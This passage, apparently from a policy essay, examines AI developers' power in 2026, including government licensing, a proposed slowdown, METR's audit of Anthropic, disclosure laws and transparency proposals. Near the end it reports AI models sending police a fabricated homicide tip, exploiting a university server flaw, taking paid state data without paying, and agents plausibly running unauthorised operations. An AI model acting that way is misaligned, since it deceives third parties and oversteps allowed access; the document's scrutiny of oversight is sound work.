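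- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.
- On 1 July Anthropic's models returned. More than 100 American institutions had got Mythos back slightly earlier.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.
- In early August the administration reportedly completed its framework but did not publish it.

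The executive order ruled out a licensing system. Just Security argued that the government could not have lawfully created one without an existing statutory power or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. The Commerce Department used its power over exports instead. Its rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could obey only by shutting everyone out. This is a reasonable guess about their motives. An official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security agencies' defences.

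Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the result as "de facto licensing" in August and again in *Lawfare* in October. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The restrictions on Anthropic made the request to OpenAI hard to refuse.

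Conner opposes this administration on many subjects, so it helps that others reached the same conclusion. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that Anthropic's case had left open whether the government was singling out one company, and that the GPT-5.6 case settled this. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the summer of 2026, but it is less certain for the period since, because outsiders can't read the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the public doesn't know which models it covers, or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

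By Dahl's standard, this is good evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to sell their models, the government wanted them to wait, and they waited. Neither company's access to computing power helped it resist. The delays were short (19 days for Anthropic and at least 12 for OpenAI), but both companies probably lost a lot of revenue.

The government's power is also open to abuse. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Conner imagines a president who gives the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, access to the newest models before an election, or who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to prove that it hadn't.

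Government pressure has had limits. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove restrictions on the use of its models, and the two have been fighting in federal court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The government could punish Anthropic and take its business elsewhere, and OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems. But the government has found it much easier to stop a company from selling a model than to make it build the one officials want.

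### The call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Musk was fighting Altman in court as recently as May. If the leaders of the main American laboratories can agree on something this important, they may resemble Mills's elite more than their rivalry suggests.

Amodei gave the details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

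David Sacks, the White House adviser who has defended open weights, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to protect it from competition. Established companies often like expensive rules because they can spread the cost over more customers than a newcomer can. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million.

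The waiting period is harder to explain as capture. Open models are about four months behind, so if a 90-day wait applied only to American frontier laboratories, they could lose up to three-quarters of their lead. The November plan is also aimed at frontier laboratories, including Anthropic. Whether it protects Anthropic from newcomers depends on how the law defines a frontier laboratory, and on whether a small company with a very efficient model would have to pay for the same tests.

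On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Customers who pay for steadily better models get less for their money if the sellers agree to improve them more slowly.

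Under American law, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their customers, but they may not agree among themselves to hold back their products. The subscribers would have to show that there was such an agreement, and since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, showing that companies behaved alike has not been enough. Public statements alone are therefore a weak basis for the case.

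The risk of such suits still makes it harder for the companies to cooperate. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that laboratories could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

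The leaders of four of the most powerful AI developers had jointly asked for the slowdown, but by early December it was still a proposal, and one of the president's advisers had publicly attacked it. If these leaders were an elite that regularly got its way, they would have had more success.

### Corporate, governmental or merged?

Mills's history of the United States offers several patterns to compare with 2026. After the Civil War, large corporations dominated a weak government and sometimes bought senators and judges. In the 1930s, business was one strong interest among several, and politicians balanced it against farmers and trade unions. After the Second World War, corporate and military leaders moved into the government and made the major decisions with it.

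The June interventions do not fit the first pattern. A government that the AI companies owned would not have taken their best products off the market. In some ways 2026 looks more like the 1930s, with voters, states, Congress and rival companies pressing for different policies. In December 2025, for example, Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws, which was close to what Leading the Future wanted. But many members of Congress, including Republicans, had opposed the leaked draft, and the final version set limits on the federal law it called for (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

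There are also signs of a merger between the leaders of AI companies and government officials. On 17 June, five days after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, Altman and Hassabis sat next to Trump at a meeting of G7 leaders in France. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, the former Secretary of the Army, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Mills put people who move between the top jobs in different institutions at the core of his power elite. But one meeting and one appointment don't show that company leaders and officials decide policy together, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how quickly relations between a company and the government can break down.

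Secret licensing could bring companies and government closer together. A company that needs the president's goodwill for every major release has a good reason to hire his former officials and avoid criticising him. The government in turn sees the strongest models early. Officials and executives would then share the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. For now the United States has an uneasy partnership in which the government is stronger when it chooses to act, but the companies know far more about the technology.

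### How the holders of compute do on the tests

The evidence that holders of compute are an exclusive group is fairly strong for chip owners and weaker for chip users. The five largest owners were all large companies by 2015. But three of the five frontier developers that Epoch AI counts among the main users are young companies (OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and Musk's xAI in 2023). A newcomer can therefore get a great deal of compute within three years, provided it has a famous founder or very rich backers.

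Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the largest owners of compute will keep their position. Estimates of ownership go back only to early 2024. The five largest owners' share has risen since then, but the industry has not been through a serious downturn. A crash would probably hurt developers with large losses much more than cloud companies with other sources of profit.

The evidence that holders of compute have power over others is mixed. They strongly influence research, but they have lost or had to wait in most of the open political disputes of 2026. However, Dahl's method can miss the power to keep a question from ever coming to a vote, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Companies decide how many chips to buy and which jobs to automate first, and in most places nobody holds a vote on either. Ohio voters got to decide about data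 centres because local campaigners put the question on the ballot. A better version of Dahl's test would also count decisions that affect many people but that no public body considers.

How easily a leader can be removed depends heavily on the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through special shares, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority at its parent company, so the other shareholders cannot outvote them. No founder has such control over Microsoft or Amazon. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The employees therefore had the power to bring back a leader, and presumably they could also have let him go. They would have less of this power if AI did most of their work.

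The government can block a model within days, but taking chips or companies away from their owners is much slower. The lawsuit that broke up the telephone company AT&T began in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold every year, it would be almost a hundred times as large after five years, which is half the time the AT&T case took.

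## Can outsiders check closed developers?

Courts can take ten years to break up a company, so for now a lot depends on whether outsiders can see what AI developers do with their chips and unreleased models. Developers may have good reasons to keep dangerous research secret, but secrecy is only safe if they are trustworthy or somebody else can check what they do.

### The argument against training in secret

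Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because, he said, he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI (artificial general intelligence). In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one this decade. His argument goes roughly like this:

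1. He guesses that three to nine months usually pass between a company first having a new ability and telling the public. With AGI, its leaders will want to wait longer, because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government that might stop them.
2. Meanwhile they will use the system to automate their own research, so fewer people will be needed to build even stronger systems.
3. A few dozen people will judge whether the system is trustworthy. Company leaders and a few officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.
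4. The company has a reason to let the president in on the secret early. A president who already knows will see a whistleblower as a traitor, and will hesitate to bring in many outside experts because any of them could leak.
5. A small group in a hurry will probably miss something. The worst faults are those that lead a system to stop people from noticing them.
6. Even if the system does what the group intends, the group could use it to take over the government. It could also commit smaller abuses, such as avoiding a trial for earlier recklessness.

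Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because it would cause a race. He now believes the race is happening anyway, and that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He still wants to keep model weights away from terrorists, but he would have companies publish their best internal test scores, explain publicly why they think their systems are safe, and let employees criticise that explanation without asking permission. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally.

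One objection to disclosure is that it helps rivals and thieves. Kokotajlo answers that rivals are already moving about as fast as they can and that China's government will find out through spying. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. A competitor also can't learn how to build the system from a safety argument.

This answer works better for disclosures such as a list of safety tests, from which a rival learns little, than for access to a model, from which it can learn a lot. MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Ten thousand researchers sending 1,300 requests each would produce as many, and a single busy research project could need more than 1,300, so monitors would struggle to tell distillation from research.

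One reader of the essay doubted that publicity would spread power at all. The reader argued that whoever sets the system's goals has the power, and that publicity may simply prompt the government to seize the developer's project. That is possible, but courts, voters and Congress could at least oppose a seizure carried out in public.

### Boards and voluntary disclosure

Outsiders have several ways to check a developer, which differ in what they reveal and to whom:

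| Check | What it reveals | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | What executives and employees tell the board | A few directors |
| Voluntary disclosure | What the developer chooses to publish | Everyone |
| Outside evaluation | Internal data, within agreed limits | A few evaluators, while the public gets their conclusions |
| Disclosure law | Safety rules, and incidents that are serious enough | The public sees the rules, officials see the incident reports |
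| Whistleblowing | What an employee has seen and dares to report | Managers or officials, sometimes journalists |
| Publishing all research | Nearly everything except the weights | Everyone |

OpenAI's board had unusual formal power in November 2023 because it ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November, four of its six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid" with them but giving no examples in public.

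Helen Toner, one of the four, said the following year that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But at the time, the employees had only a vague accusation to weigh against their support for a popular leader and the prospect that their shares would soon make many of them rich. When almost all of them threatened to leave, the board gave in, and Toner and two of the others lost their seats.

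The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety, led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot judge whether the directors were right. But their defeat shows that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if it depends on him for information and cannot explain its decision to the staff.

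The public has to rely mostly on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic, for example, has a Transparency Hub that summarises the abilities, safety tests and safeguards of its Claude models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, tries to measure how much developers across the industry disclose. The researchers check 100 indicators for each developer, such as whether it reveals where its training data came from, how much compute it used and how many people use the model. Developers get one point or none for each indicator, and can contest their scores before publication.

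*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain part of the fall. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest of the 13 companies, at 14 each. Excluding them would raise the average only to about 45, so they don't explain most of the drop. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business, although IBM is not at the frontier.

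The index awards points for disclosing something, but its scores don't show whether a disclosure is complete or fair. To check that, somebody has to compare the disclosure with what the developer knows.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, made such a comparison in autumn 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the process Kokotajlo fears will happen out of sight. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

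METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes largely from an index that combines many tests. Its value depends on how the analysts treat the data:

| Analysis | Speed compared with before | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternatives | 1.1 | 13 |
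| With other developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| Highest of the alternatives | 2.9 | 35 |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

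Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of what was holding the research back. Readers can therefore see that the acceleration factor lies between 1.1 and 2.9, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on two.

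Kokotajlo's compromise is to publish what a system can do and why it is safe, but withhold what would help a rival build it. The two are harder to separate when the danger is the speed of research itself, because evidence of the danger may also help a rival go faster.

The evaluators still learned something important that the public could not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have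 told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in its amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests that the review may have played a part, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm this.

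### How independent can an invited evaluator be?

METR takes no money from Anthropic for this work, though it accepted free use of Claude. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is harder to address. Bot Mutiny reports that, halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. METR could disclose this but could not carry out the check.

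Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might run without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that such agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, though not make them very hard to stop. Any company could have left the study without the public hearing about it. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

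Criticism has not so far ended an evaluator's access, at least not at Anthropic. In May 2026 METR publicly judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey the company had used. Anthropic gave METR access again three months later. METR and the safety group Redwood Research also published weaknesses they had found in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. But METR warns that criticising redactions could affect its access in future.

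Evaluators also become targets for spies. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff who work on an unreleased model refer to it by a codename. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Developers' concern about theft is reasonable, even when it is also convenient for them, because each additional auditor would be another place where secrets could leak.

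### Disclosure laws and whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois have made some of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some of the unreleased systems that worry Kokotajlo.

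Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The public sees little of these reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the justification was honest.

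New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the fine itself is unlikely to deter it. The publicity and the threat of a lawsuit probably matter more.

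A new Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Unlike the companies that hosted METR, developers covered by the law can't cancel these audits. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may publish.

These laws work only if someone notices when a company conceals something, and often only an employee can. When Kokotajlo resigned, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. He refused, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million. After journalists revealed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and he kept his shares.

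SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who handle safety risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law doesn't protect an engineer who works on something else and notices the problem, or anyone who goes straight to a newspaper. But it gives the employees it covers a state official to turn to, which would be valuable if the federal government were helping the developer keep the secret.

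### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident on 18 July 2026 shows how these checks would work on an ordinary failure. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

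Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in anywhere, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October (or on the 8th, by Anthropic's own account) and published a report on the 9th. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

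Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude had submitted a false tip, and another nine to warn the police. It was slow mainly because it was not watching closely enough. The police could not have found out themselves. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they were unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

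None of the outside checks would have done much better. METR's staff had been at Anthropic for almost seven weeks when the company found the tip, but they were studying a different question. SB 53 counts an incident as critical mainly when it involves death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a false tip in a spam folder almost certainly doesn't qualify. Even if it did, the law's 15-day reporting deadline would have run from 28 September, when Anthropic found the tip. The 72-hour deadline in New York's law would also have started only once Anthropic knew of the incident, so neither deadline would have led the company to find it sooner.

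The same report described more serious behaviour. While looking for a scientific tool it could not reach, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. Mythos 5 got data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring catches such actions.

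Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all this, since hardly anyone else could have. But a company that discloses its own failures also chooses which ones to include and how to describe them. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Anthropic has agreed to something close to that for a set of earlier cybersecurity incidents. METR will have at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to records outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are free to share confidential information.

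### Governments' own secrets

When officials do the checking, part of the problem moves into the government. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving public agencies and notified each agency, but did not name them publicly, partly because organisations had asked it not to. Citizens therefore can't ask their own state whether Claude got into its database.

The federal government has been even less open about its tests of new models. As of early November, it was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some analysts consider the framework a licensing system in practice. Some details of dangerous abilities should stay secret, but officials could, without helping hackers, publish which models the framework covers, how long a review may take and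 how a company can appeal. Without this information, outsiders can't check the developers or the officials who review them.

### Publishing the research or admitting auditors

AI 2040, a scenario about how the United States and China might agree to control AI development, proposes the most radical answer, "total research transparency". Nearly all frontier research would be public almost immediately, including code, algorithms and records of experiments. The weights and some of the training data would stay locked inside the data centre.

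Companies would do their research in data centres separate from those that serve customers. Anyone could buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on a model still in training. The centres would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, auction that capacity and copy everything that leaves into a public database.

The limit is meant to protect the model's weights. Sending out Kimi K3's 1.6 terabytes would take 18.5 days at full speed, or about five years if a thief hid the file in 1 percent of the traffic. But a new algorithm can fit into a megabyte, which would take only a second to send. The plan accepts this and includes a very rough estimate that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects.

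In return, thousands of people could look for mistakes in a safety argument. An attempt to train a secret loyalty into a model would leave a public trail. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their competitors would get them at once.

However, sharing algorithms favours whoever owns the most compute, as Bostrom argued, so the plan also needs firm limits on how companies use their compute. Developers might avoid safety tests that could publicly embarrass them. The plan also depends on an agreement between two governments that disagree about whether distillation is theft.

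A narrower version would keep the researchers and the chips behind a security barrier and admit only vetted auditors, including some from the United States and China. The auditors would see enough to verify the agreement, and the public would get reports that both sides had approved. By the same rough estimate, a little under half of algorithmic progress would still leak, mostly because people remember what they have seen. A few busy auditors would also notice less than a large public would, and the two governments could agree to hide something that embarrassed them both.

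Vetted auditors seem the more realistic choice for the next few years, because companies already admit some and Illinois will soon require audits. But the auditors would need rights that METR didn't have. A developer should not be able to cancel a check halfway through, and someone else should decide which redactions are necessary. A judge or a panel of retired engineers could compare the redacted text with the reason given for redacting it.

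### Evidence that would justify trust

A developer could start by showing that it finds its own failures. Two teams could search the same three months of records separately. If one found 40 incidents and the other found 30, with 24 on both lists, the total would be about

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the teams would have found 46, so about four would still be missing. The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kind of incident, which is likely if they use the same monitoring software. Auditors should therefore also plant harmless fake incidents of unusual kinds and measure how many the company finds and how quickly. Finding Anthropic's next false tip in two days instead of 72 would be better evidence of improvement than another promise.

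Each year, auditors could also compare a sample of a company's public statements with the private documents behind them. One sentence about a "factor of 2" doesn't establish a pattern. If 18 of 20 sampled statements gave readers a fair idea of what the company believed, people would have good reason to trust its unchecked statements. They would have good reason to distrust them if nearly all the errors made the company look safer.

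Finally, developers could publish redacted evidence after a delay. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so most of what Anthropic redacted in November 2026 should be of little use to competitors by the end of 2028. Readers could then see whether the hidden data supported a doubling rather than 1.3, and decide how much to trust METR the next time it asks them to take its word.
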